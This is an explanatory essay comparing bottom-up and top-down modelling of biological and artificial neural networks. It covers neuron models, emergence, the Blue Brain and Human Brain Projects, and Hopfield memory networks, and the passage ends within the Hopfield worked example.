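# Top-down and bottom-up modelling of neural networks: can single neurons explain the behaviour of the whole?

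## What it means to model a neural network from its neurons or as a whole

A neural network is a large set of simple units, called neurons, connected so that the activity of one affects the activity of others. Brains are networks of living cells. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind face recognition and chatbots, are mathematical functions that run on computers, and their "neurons" only roughly resemble biological ones. Both kinds of network do things that no single neuron in them does. A phone can tell its owner's face from a stranger's, and a monkey can tell one face from another, but neither needs a single neuron that does the recognising. Researchers mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether an explanation should begin with the neurons and their connections, with a description of the network as a whole, or with the job that the network came to do.

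In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) measured how much a few units contribute to recognising faces. They ran 22,357 images of 3,531 people through an artificial network trained to identify people. The network's final description of each face consisted of the activity of 512 units. The team then deleted units at random and measured how well the rest could identify people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 512 units scored close to 1, sixteen scored 0.95, four scored 0.80 and two scored 0.72. It made no difference which units remained. Even single units carried information about identity, which explained 69% of the variation in a unit's response on average. Information about the angle of the head was spread across more units. All 512 together gave the angle to within about seven degrees,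 but 32 did no better than chance. Parde and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in directions in the space of all the units' activity, where each direction is a particular weighted combination of many units.

Individual units still differ. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found that a subset of units in a face-recognition network were selective for particular identities and important for recognition. "No neuron recognises the face" is therefore best read as meaning that no neuron is enough by itself.

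Something similar holds in the brain. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded face-selective cells in macaques and modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum of image features. At first the weights suited detecting that a face was present. About a tenth of a second after the picture appeared, in an event that lasted less than 20 milliseconds, the cells switched together to weights that suited telling one face from another. A recording from one cell would show only that this cell had changed its preference. It takes many cells to show that the change was concerted. (The opposite idea, one cell for each face, is a straw man, according to Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*.)

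### The neuron and the network

Biological neurons communicate by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. The simplest widely used model of a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell membrane as a slightly leaky store of electric charge. A textbook chapter, Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, derives its equation from elementary circuit theory:

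τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the membrane, du/dt is the rate at which it changes, and u_rest is the voltage of an undisturbed cell. The term −(u − u_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, more strongly the further it is from rest. I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons or from an experimenter's electrode, R is the resistance of the membrane, and R · I(t) is the effect of the input. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage responds, and is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. The equation doesn't produce spikes by itself, so the modeller adds a rule that counts a spike and resets u to a lower value whenever u reaches a threshold.

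Under a steady current, the voltage climbs towards u_rest + R · I and levels off. If that level is below the threshold, the neuron never fires. If it is one and a half times as far above rest as the threshold is, and each reset returns the voltage to rest, the equation gives a spike about every 11 milliseconds, or about 90 a second. Because of the rule, a small increase in input near the threshold turns silence into regular firing.

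Cessac and Samuelides, in *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics*, rank neuron models by how close they are to biology. The model that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 is at the detailed end, with equations for the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the membrane. Integrate-and-fire models are less detailed. Firing-rate models are simpler still. They replace individual spikes with their frequency over a window of perhaps 100 milliseconds, and so discard any information in the exact timing. The simplest models treat each neuron as either on or off.

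The artificial neuron belongs near the bottom of this ranking. It computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the activities of the units that feed into it, the w's are weights (the strengths of those connections, positive or negative), b is a constant offset, and f is a nonlinearity, such as an S-shaped curve or a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training a network means adjusting its weights and offsets until its outputs are good.

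Without the nonlinearity, a stack of such units would amount to a single weighted sum. The nonlinearity lets even a tiny network compute functions that none of its units could compute alone. One example is responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single on-off unit can't do this, because if either input alone is enough to reach the threshold, both together will exceed it. A network of three units can do it. An "either" unit fires when at least one input is on, a "both" unit fires when both are, and an output unit fires when "either" is active and "both" is not.

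In larger networks, connections outnumber units. A thousand units with a connection in each direction between every pair have 999,000 connections. Two successive layers of 512 artificial neurons contain 1,024 units, joined by 262,144 weights. Gerstner, Sprekeler and Deco (2012), in *Theory and Simulation in Neuroscience*, describe networks of billions of neurons, each with thousands of connections, and ask how experiments could ever determine so many parameters.

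Cessac and Samuelides point out that coupled neurons can behave in ways nobody could infer from studying them uncoupled, and that even weak coupling can suddenly change the behaviour of the whole. Someone who starts from neurons will take this as a reason to measure the connections with great care. They add that some properties of the individual neuron may become irrelevant once it is part of a network, which someone who prefers to model the whole will take as a reason to leave much of the neuron out.

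### Three meanings of "top-down"

Bottom-up modelling starts by describing the units and their connections, then derives or simulates what the network does. The term "top-down" is less clear because it has at least three meanings, and people who argue about it are often using different ones.

Gerstner and colleagues call modelling top-down when the modeller starts from a known function of the brain, such as working memory, and deduces how the neurons should behave to achieve it. Theories of associative memory, such as Hopfield's network, came about this way, and so did theories of learning from reward. Psychologists proposed that animals learn from the difference between the reward they expected and the reward they got, and computer scientists built algorithms on the same principle. Later, in the 1990s, Schultz and colleagues found dopamine neurons in the midbrain whose activity resembles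 that difference.

"Top-down" can also mean describing the whole through collective variables, quantities that each summarise many units. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* (Ramezanian Panahi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual analogy of temperature. The temperature of a gas depends on the average motion of its molecules, but an engineer can work with it while ignoring the individual molecules. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, notes that "top-down" is sometimes used in this sense, to mean working at an intermediate scale and leaving out microscopic detail.

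But a collective variable can also be derived from models of single neurons, as Gerstner and colleagues describe. Theorists simplify the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron to an integrate-and-fire neuron, then calculate the activity of a whole population, meaning the number of spikes it emits in a short time window. Each neuron has inputs from so many others that only their average matters, so the theorists can replace thousands of separate influences with one. The resulting mean-field model contains no individual neurons, although every step in deriving it was bottom-up.

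Research on decision-making has mixed bottom-up and top-down modelling so thoroughly that neither label describes the whole effort. Psychologists had long fitted reaction times with a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The model fitted well, but nobody could say what its parameters meant biologically. Other researchers simulated two groups of spiking neurons that inhibit each other, choosing the parameters partly to match observed decisions. Theorists then used mean-field methods to reduce millions of equations to two, and under certain conditions to a one-dimensional version of the psychologists' model.

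The last meaning of top-down and bottom-up concerns what researchers value. In *Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience*, Rosas, Luppi and colleagues describe two research cultures. Bottom-up researchers want firm results and will narrow a question until they can answer it in a controlled experiment. The paper's example is Eric Kandel, who studied memory as the fading response of a sea slug to repeated prodding, which let him examine the slug's synapses in great detail. Top-down researchers tackle the big question directly and accept rough answers, as the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann did when he reached correct results through incomplete arguments. Rosas and colleagues compare the difference to precision and accuracy in target shooting. Bottom-up shots land close together but perhaps far from the bullseye, while top-down shots scatter widely around it. They consider both cultures valid and want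 reviewers and funders to stop judging one by the standards of the other.

This is sensible advice about how researchers treat each other and how research is funded, but it doesn't address the factual disagreements, such as whether a network would behave differently if its neurons had different ion channels.

Particle physicists use "top-down" for the opposite direction, from short distances to long ones, and neuroscientists also use it for signals that travel from higher brain areas to lower ones. "Bottom-up" can mislead a little too, because *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models whose basic elements are whole brain regions, each containing a vast number of neurons. In the sections below, top-down modelling means starting from the behaviour, function or overall state of the network and, in some cases, working towards its parts. This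 covers both the functional and the collective-variable senses, which the text distinguishes where the difference matters.

### Weak and strong emergence

McKenzie calls a property "emergent" if a whole has it but its parts do not, as water is wet although a single water molecule is not. Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong. Wetness is presumably weakly emergent, meaning that someone who knew everything about water molecules and the forces between them could derive it, however long and unobvious the calculation. A strongly emergent property could not be derived from such knowledge even in principle, with unlimited time.

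Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, draws a similar line. He counts artificial neural networks among the standard cases of weak emergence, because their behaviour can be deduced from simple units and interactions, though perhaps with great difficulty. He also objects that novelty alone is too easy a test, since filing cabinets and decks of cards pass it. The three-unit network above passes it too, though its behaviour is obvious once explained. On Chalmers's view, whether people call a property emergent depends partly on how hard they find it to deduce.

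The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that strong emergence is the more controversial idea because it conflicts with the view that physical facts determine everything else. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of it. It is hard to find anyone who defends strong emergence outside the debate about consciousness. When Turkheimer and colleagues accused two well-known theories of the brain of relying on it, the science blogger Neuroskeptic wondered in *How Emergent is the Brain?* whether anyone really believed in strong emergence. It is unclear what else there could be besides the units and their interactions.

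Nearly everyone in the dispute over neural networks accepts only the weak kind, so they don't disagree about whether a network has powers beyond those of its neurons and their connections acting together. But being able to deduce a system's behaviour in principle can help very little in practice. McKenzie points out that physicists knew the laws governing electrons and nuclei and still failed to predict most new states of matter, including superconductivity, which experimenters found and theorists explained only afterwards.

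### Predicting, simulating, controlling and explaining

People who say they understand a network may mean any of four things, and they can achieve one without the others.

Predicting a network means saying in advance what it will do. Senden and colleagues cite a speech and language model that accurately predicts activity across the brain's language areas during everyday conversation, although nothing in the model's architecture reflects biology. Its accuracy doesn't show how the brain produces that activity.

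Simulating a network means building a working model of its parts and running it. As a contrasting example, Senden and colleagues give a biophysically detailed model of the entire cortex that reproduces activity recorded at several scales but performs no meaningful behaviour. Gerstner and colleagues explain another limit of simulation, which is that it shows what happens only for the parameter settings someone has tried. A mathematical theory can cover every setting, but only for fairly simple models.

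Control is the ability to deliberately change what the network does. Good prediction does not guarantee control. A barometer helps to predict storms, but moving its needle does not stop them. Control also does not always require microscopic knowledge. McKenzie gives the example of a programmer, who reliably controls a computer by editing its software without knowing anything about the paths of individual electrons.

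Explaining a network means answering "why" questions about it, such as which ingredients its behaviour depends on and which could have been different. Ramezanian Panahi and colleagues argue that explanation, rather than forecasting, is the main point of science. But researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. Someone who asks why a network recognises faces might accept a list of connections, a pair of equations for its overall activity, or the fact that its training rewarded telling people apart. These answer different questions, and each side tends to regard its own question as the important one.

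### The positions and the questions

There are three main positions. The first is that the network's behaviour can be derived from sufficiently accurate measurements of single neurons and their connections. The second is that the whole network can be modelled directly with collective variables, because most details of the neurons make no difference at that scale. The third is that the task and training that shaped the network explain its behaviour, and that its particular neurons are one of many possible ways to perform the task.

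Five questions divide them:

1. Does the collective behaviour of a network depend on the details of its neurons?
2. Can researchers predict the activity of a nervous system from a map of its wiring?
3. Is the single neuron a meaningful part of an artificial network, or only a convenient place to take a measurement?
4. For language models, does work on individual neurons or on overall activity give better prediction and control?
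5. If somebody built a complete and correct model of every neuron in a network, would that be an explanation of what the network does?

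## The case for starting with single neurons

Explaining a nervous system from its neurons means working upwards from measured parts, an approach that has already succeeded for the nerve impulse. In 1952 two Cambridge physiologists, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, wrote equations for the electric currents that cross the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre, and used them to calculate the shape and speed of a nerve impulse. Most later bottom-up projects follow the same method. Researchers measure the parts separately, describe them mathematically, put them together, and check whether the combined model does something they did not fit it to do.

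### The nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is hard to analyse because the voltage across the membrane controls how easily sodium and potassium ions cross it, and the ions change the voltage as they cross. Hodgkin and Huxley solved this problem with a voltage clamp, a circuit that supplies whatever current is needed to hold the voltage at a chosen value. No impulse can occur while the voltage is fixed, and the current from the clamp shows how much charge the ions are carrying. The squid's giant nerve fibre suited this work because it is about half a millimetre thick, wide enough to hold an electrode.

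Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, summed up the measurements in one main equation:

I = C · dV/dt + g_K · n⁴ · (V − V_K) + g_Na · m³h · (V − V_Na) + g_L · (V − V_L)

I is the total current through a patch of membrane, and V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium, and by a small leak of other ions. Each g is a maximum conductance, meaning how easily that kind of ion can cross when nothing blocks it, and V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which each flow would stop. The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the maximum is available at any moment. Each obeys an equation of the same form. For n it is

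dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage.

One way to picture this is that potassium can cross the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position, and n is the fraction of particles in that position. At rest n is about 0.32, so n⁴ is about 0.01 and potassium has 1% of its maximum conductance. When Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage of one fibre by 109 millivolts, n rose to 0.96 and the conductance rose to 85% of the maximum. The fourth power makes the conductance rise slowly at first, as it did in the recordings. A fifth or sixth power might have matched this slow start better, but Hodgkin and Huxley decided the improvement wasn't worth the complication.

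The model needs two quantities for sodium, m and h, because sodium conductance rises and then falls again even if the voltage stays high. During an impulse, m increases quickly as the voltage rises and lets sodium in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls and shuts the sodium off, while the slower n lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down.

Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted their equations only to recordings from clamped fibres. To test them, they let the voltage in the equations change freely, as it does in an unclamped fibre. For a travelling impulse, they had to guess a speed and solve the equations in small steps. The calculated voltage ran off towards infinity if the guess was wrong and returned to rest if it was right. The speed that worked was 18.8 metres per second, compared with the 21.2 they had measured in the same fibre. The equations also gave roughly the right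 shape and height for the impulse, the right threshold for setting it off, and the short period afterwards when the fibre is hard to excite again. However, the calculated peak was too sharp, and the calculated loss of potassium from the fibre was too large.

They made no adjustments to get this agreement. They added that adjusting would have been very difficult, because they usually couldn't tell in advance how changing one equation would affect the final result. The impulse is therefore a case of weak emergence within a single nerve fibre.

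Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned ion channels, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, though people often describe their 1952 model as a set of equations for channels. They saw little hope of calculating the conductances from first principles, and called their equations an empirical description that others of a very different form might have matched. So they started from the behaviour of the membrane, which is not the lowest level, and derived the behaviour of the fibre from it.

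This supports starting with neurons, because it means that modellers don't have to start with atoms. But it also shows that a model can succeed while ignoring what its parts are made of, and people who model whole networks make the same argument about neurons. The squid experiment was also limited to one fibre of one cell. It showed that the fibre's behaviour follows from its membrane, but left open whether a network's behaviour follows from its neurons.

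### Known parts and a very large search

*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) begins with a handful of sand, which nobody in 1900 could have imagined turning into a microchip. Once physicists had worked out how the particles in silicon behave, engineers could design chips by starting from components with known properties, simulating combinations of them, and building the ones that worked. Edward Boyden, who develops tools for studying the brain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that discovery in a mature science depends less on luck and more on design.

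Boyden and Körding think neuroscience still works mostly from the top down. Researchers observe an effect, think of a hypothesis and test it. But the brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule, so almost any particular guess about which of them produce an effect will be wrong. Even a correct guess reveals only a few of the mechanisms involved. Boyden and Körding also think that discoveries in neuroscience don't build on each other as they do in electronics. Finding cells in the visual system that respond to lines at a particular angle was a major achievement, but it did not make the next discovery much easier.

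They propose to start with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, which it uses to feed, mate, flee and make decisions. Researchers mapped its wiring decades ago, and more recently they have measured which genes each of its cells uses and recorded activity throughout its nervous system while stimulating single neurons. But these datasets are too small for a model of the whole worm, and they come from different worms, so they are hard to combine.

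Under this plan, researchers would map the molecules in each neuron and calculate their electrical effects, much as Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the nerve impulse, to explain how molecules produce the neuron's behaviour. They would also stimulate each neuron in turn with light and record what happens in all the others, to explain how neurons produce the behaviour of the worm. Ideally they would then preserve the same worm and map its wiring and molecules, so that all the measurements describe one animal. They could test the resulting model by deleting the same ion channel in the model and in a real worm and comparing the effects.

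This would take a lot of data even for a worm. Stimulating every neuron once and recording from all the others gives 90,902 measurements of how one neuron affects another. These measurements aren't enough, because effects don't simply add up. In the three-unit network described earlier, the output responds to either input alone but not to both together, so testing the inputs one at a time would wrongly suggest that it responds to both. The worm has 45,451 pairs of neurons to stimulate, and far more groups of three. Boyden and Körding allow for stimulating groups, and say that the work would take many animals. Nobody will test every combination, so the model will have to predict the effects of most of them from what researchers know about each neuron.

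The comparison with microchips is weaker than it first appears, because engineers know a chip's parts and purpose before they start. They make transistors in a few standard types and choose how to connect them. Boyden and Körding acknowledge the difference in parts, and say that this is why the field needs technology that measures the many parameters of each neuron, but they don't address the difference in purpose. Still, their complaint about the number of hypotheses is strong and doesn't depend on the comparison. If thousands of cell types might matter, measuring all of them once could well take less work than guessing one at a time.

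### Building a piece of rat cortex

The most thorough attempt to build a piece of mammalian brain from its neurons came from the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex, the brain's outer layer, in the area that processes touch from the hind legs of two-week-old rats. This volume, about the size of a large grain of sand, contained about 31,000 neurons. Nobody could measure all of them or their connections, so the team measured a sample and used rules to fill in the rest.

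The researchers first sorted neurons by shape. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain and injected them with dye. The dye showed the branches of 2,052 neurons well enough for experts to classify them, and the researchers traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. They found 55 types. To avoid filling the model with identical copies, they made variants of the traced neurons by slightly changing the angles and lengths of their branches.

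Next they sorted neurons by how they fire. In response to a steady current, some neurons fire regularly, some slow down and some stutter. The team found 11 such patterns, and combining these with the shapes gave 207 types of neuron. For each type they built an electrical model from up to 13 kinds of ion channel, using equations in the style of Hodgkin and Huxley. A computer search adjusted the density of each channel until the model produced spikes of the right height, width and frequency. The team then tested each model neuron on stimuli that had not been used in the fitting, and kept the models that still behaved like real cells, which were about 40% of the total.

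They then placed the neurons. Published counts of neuron density in the cortex ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, all too low to account for the known number of synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. The team counted again in fresh tissue and found about 109,000. This is a good argument for the method, because combining separate measurements in one model exposed a contradiction between them that no single study had revealed.

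The connections were the most difficult part. With all the branches in place, the outgoing branches of neurons touched the receiving branches of others at about 637 million points. Real neurons form synapses at only a small fraction of the places where they touch, so the team removed touches according to rules based on the few connections that anatomists had studied closely. One such rule was that connected neurons usually share several synapses. About 37 million synapses remained. The model's wiring is therefore a statistical guess, which should have the right number of synapses between two types of neuron but doesn't match the wiring of any particular rat.

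Finally, Markram and colleagues had to set the strengths of the synapses. Experimenters had measured these for only a few of the 1,941 kinds of connection in the model. When the team used the published values, the simulated responses were too weak. They concluded that a known technical problem had made the published values too low, and raised them until the simulated responses matched the measured ones. This meant multiplying the values by about three for excitatory synapses (which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire) and by about two for inhibitory ones (which make it less likely). They then used averages for the connections that nobody had measured, and checked the results against ten kinds of connection that they had left out. The correlation was 0.6, which is fairly good but still allows large errors.

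### What the rat model reproduced

In one check, the team estimated that the volume contained about 184 million synapses, including those from neurons outside it. A separate count with an electron microscope gave 182 million.

The model's best result was predicting how calcium changes the way neurons fire together. Experimenters usually keep slices of brain in fluid with about twice as much calcium as the fluid in a living brain, and calcium affects how reliably synapses work. At the level used for slices, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one a second. Lowering the calcium to the level in a living brain stopped the bursts, and the neurons fired irregularly and out of step. Markram and colleagues then tried this with real slices and saw the same change. This may be because lowering the calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones, which in the model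 shifts the balance between them by a factor of about 3.5 in favour of inhibition.

The team next compared the model with experiments on living animals, without adjusting its parameters to improve the match. They imitated the flick of a whisker by activating 60 incoming fibres at once. As in real rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory neurons generally responded first, but fewer neurons reduced their firing than in the rats. Another experiment had found that some neurons, called choristers, fire in step with the rest of the population, while others, called soloists, do not. The model contained both, and predicted that soloists would be mostly inhibitory neurons and choristers mostly pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type.

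The claim that the model did all this "without parameter tuning" needs some qualification, because the team had already raised the synaptic strengths to match measured responses between pairs of cells. For every comparison with living animals, they also set the model's calcium close to the level at which the bursts disappear, and some results depended on this choice. For example, a pattern in which three neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order vanished at lower calcium. The chosen level is a little higher than measurements from awake animals suggest. Still, these are few adjustments for a model of this size, and the team did not choose them separately for each result.

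It is less clear how much of this required such a detailed model. Markram and colleagues built 42 versions of the circuit, with different random wiring and with measurements from five rats, and the change from bursts to irregular firing appeared in every one, so the exact wiring evidently didn't matter much. They also note that theorists had already used far simpler models to show that changing the balance between excitation and inhibition changes the state of a network. The detailed model added the role of calcium and the contributions of particular layers and cell types, which a model without cell types could not have provided.

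The model also left out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical connections between neurons, and chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole regions behave. It mostly left out fibres from outside the volume, which account for about 80% of the synapses there. Its synapses did not change with experience, so it could not learn. It did not reproduce any of a rat's behaviour, or the slow alternation between active and silent periods that occurs in living cortex, perhaps because this alternation depends on other parts of the brain.

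The missing input remained a problem in later versions of the model. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* uses a version with 211,712 neurons, most of whose synapses are still missing, and compensates by injecting random input into every cell. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes how that input is set, with the aim of producing low, irregular firing and realistic responses to whisker stimulation. This is a sensible way to get a usable model, but low firing rates and realistic whisker responses then no longer count as evidence that the model is right.

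### A whole mouse cortex

One way to supply missing input is to simulate more of the brain. In 2025 a team that included Anton Arkhipov, of the Allen Institute in Seattle, simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, more than 40 times as many neurons as the later Blue Brain circuit. Fugaku took about half a minute to simulate each second of activity.

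That is fast enough for experiments that last seconds or minutes, so computing power is no longer a good reason to think that bottom-up models of a whole mouse cortex are impossible. But Arkhipov cautioned that being able to run such a simulation does not make it accurate. A computer will run 26 billion synapses at the same speed even if their strengths are wrong, and data on those strengths are now harder to get than computing power.

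### The Human Brain Project

Markram had wanted to go much further. In 2009 he said it was possible to build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, with Markram as director. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that he promised to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The circuit that Markram and colleagues published two years into the project had 31,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, so they would have had to make the circuit nearly three million times larger, using measurements that mostly can't be made in living people.

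Many neuroscientists had doubted the promise from the start, but a funding decision in 2014 set off open protest. Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies abilities such as memory and language, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a letter to the European Commission, complaining that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. Markram attributed the protest to some neuroscientists not being ready to unite behind a single vision.

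The decision to cut cognitive neuroscience is relevant to the dispute between top-down and bottom-up modelling. Researchers who expect behaviour to emerge from a correct model of the cells can leave the study of behaviour until later, but those who start from behaviour will think that a model built without it has no target. The independent experts whom the EU appointed to look into the quarrel sided with the second group, at least on what the project should fund, and recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back and stating the scientific goals more clearly. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person committee with a larger one.

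The project then shifted from simulating a whole brain to building tools for other researchers. Over ten years it involved about 500 scientists and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, compared with the €1 billion originally promised. When it ended in September 2023, it had not simulated a human brain. Blue Brain, which had moved on to reconstructing the mouse brain, closed in December 2024. Its non-profit successor, the Open Brain Institute, offers Blue Brain's models and software to other researchers.

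Critics inside and outside the project thought it had not combined its many pieces into a whole. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who was a member, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not involved, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. This objection is about more than bad management, because if the goal is simply to understand the brain, nobody can say which measurements to make first or when a model is detailed enough.

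Defenders reply that the project's main products were its tools and data. Its researchers made a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, found six previously unknown areas in the front of the brain, and mapped about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They put much of this on EBRAINS, an online platform where other scientists can use the data and run simulations. John Ngai, who directs the American government's BRAIN Initiative, argued that collecting data without a hypothesis is defensible when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. Boyden and Körding similarly argue for measuring the parts before guessing how they work. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, suspected that the project might never have been funded without such an absurdly ambitious goal.

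The defence is fair to the people who did the work, but it changes the claim, because an atlas can be useful whether or not anyone can derive a brain's behaviour from its neurons. One of the project's most prominent medical applications used models built from brain scans, which don't show individual neurons. In a trial with 356 people at 11 French hospitals, researchers tested whether such a model of a patient's brain could help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin.

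The project's failure to simulate a brain doesn't show that bottom-up modelling is wrong, either. The project tried to build the largest possible system from very incomplete measurements, and its leaders quarrelled over money. Boyden and Körding propose modelling a worm with 302 neurons instead of a brain with 86 billion, using measured connections where Blue Brain had to infer them. If their approach fails, we won't be able to blame the size of the brain.

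## The case for modelling the whole network directly

Someone can favour modelling a network as a whole and still think bottom-up projects could succeed. Suppose Boyden and Körding completed their simulated worm and every neuron in it behaved correctly. They would still have to decide which of its many changing variables to look at, and how to combine them, before they could say what the nervous system was doing. People who model the whole think that collective behaviour has its own variables and laws, and that researchers can often find these without a complete description of the parts.

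### More is different

Physicists had this argument about matter first. In *More Is Different* (1972), the theoretical physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same basic laws govern everything, including minds and bodies. But he disagreed with colleagues who thought that only the people looking for those laws were doing fundamental work. He argued that being able to trace a phenomenon back to simple laws doesn't mean we can start from those laws and work out which phenomena will occur.

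His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen can slip through the base and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens about 30 billion times a second, so over any ordinary length of time the molecule points no particular way. A similar molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had measured any flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip. The laws are the same in every case, but for large enough molecules it is more useful to ask which way round the molecule is than how fast it flips.

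Physicists call this broken symmetry, because the laws have no preferred direction and the object does. In a large system the change can be sudden, as when a liquid freezes. Such changes are perfectly sharp only in an imaginary system with infinitely many parts, and Anderson thought that this made them hard to derive from the behaviour of the parts. Three or ten particles whirling around each other have no definite shape. Physicists already knew how a large body shaped like an American football would rotate and vibrate, which is how they recognised that some atomic nuclei have that shape. They used an idea about collective behaviour to understand a fairly small number of particles.

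McKenzie's example is superconductivity, which Anderson said took 30 years to explain after physicists had every necessary law. Even so, it is only weakly emergent. It is uncertain how well the argument applies to brains, and Anderson himself warned that there might be no useful parallel between the simplest physical cases and complex biological ones. He also expected building up from the parts to be all but impossible, which now looks too pessimistic. Markram's simulated rat cortex did switch from bursts to irregular firing when the team lowered the calcium. But to notice the switch, the team had to look at a collective variable, the degree to which thousands of neurons were firing in step.

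### Hopfield's network

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield applied this way of thinking to memory. He asked whether useful computation could arise among many simple neurons, as magnetism arises among many atoms. He wanted properties that did not depend on the details. Sound, for example, needs molecules to collide, but almost any realistic force between them will do.

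The memory he had in mind returns a whole item when given part of it. From one author's name and a year, it should produce the full reference to a physics article, even if the name is misspelt.

Each unit in the network has two states, firing at full rate or not firing. Hopfield mostly wrote these as 1 and 0, but the mathematics is tidier with +1 and −1, which he also considered. The state of unit i is sᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to unit i from unit j. Every unit can connect to every other, but not to itself. Units update one at a time, in random order. When its turn comes, unit i adds up what it receives from the others:

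hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ (summing over every j except i)

It then becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if the total is negative. If the total is zero, it does not change.

The weight wᵢⱼ is calculated by multiplying the values of units i and j in each pattern the network is supposed to remember, then adding up the results. Each pattern therefore raises the weight between two units if their values match and lowers it if they differ. This resembles an idea about learning in real brains, usually credited to the psychologist Donald Hebb, that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. The weights are also symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

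Hopfield then defined a quantity for the whole network, which he called its energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ (summing over all i and j with i ≠ j)

A pair of units lowers E if the two match and their weight is positive, or if they differ and their weight is negative. E therefore measures how badly the current activity fits the weights. It is called energy because the same formula gives the energy of a simple model of a magnet in physics. It does not measure the energy that a brain or a computer uses.

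No update can raise E. To see why, suppose that unit i switches from sᵢ to a new value sᵢ′. Only the terms that contain unit i can change. Each of its pairs appears twice in the sum, once as ij and once as ji, and symmetry makes the two equal. This cancels the ½, so the terms for unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. Since hᵢ depends only on the other units, it stays the same while unit i switches, and the change in energy is

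ΔE = −(sᵢ′ − sᵢ) hᵢ

If the unit switches to +1, the bracket equals +2, and hᵢ must be positive or the unit would not have switched. If it switches to −1, the bracket equals −2 and hᵢ must be negative. In both cases the product is positive, so E falls by twice the size of hᵢ. If the unit does not switch, E stays the same.

A network of N units has a finite number of possible states, 2ᴺ. Because every switch lowers E, the network can never return to a state it has left, so it must eventually come to rest in a state where no unit would switch. For the network to work as a memory, its stored patterns must be resting states, and nearby states must lead to them.

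### A memory in four units

A network of four units can store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). Units 1 and 3 match, as do units 2 and 4, so the weight between the units in each of these pairs is +1. The other four pairs differ, so their weights are −1. When the network is in the stored state, multiplying each pair's weight by the values of its two units gives +1. The sum counts each of the six pairs twice, so E = −½ × 12 = −6.

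Now flip unit 1, so that the state is (−1, −1, +1, −1). The three pairs that include unit 1 no longer fit their weights, while the other three still do. They cancel, and E = 0. When unit 1 updates, it receives

h₁ = (−1)(−1) + (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

This is positive, so unit 1 switches back to +1. The energy falls by 2 × 3 to −6, and the memory is complete again. Updating another unit first makes no difference, because units 2, 3 and 4 receive −1, +1 and −1, which are already their values, so they don't change.

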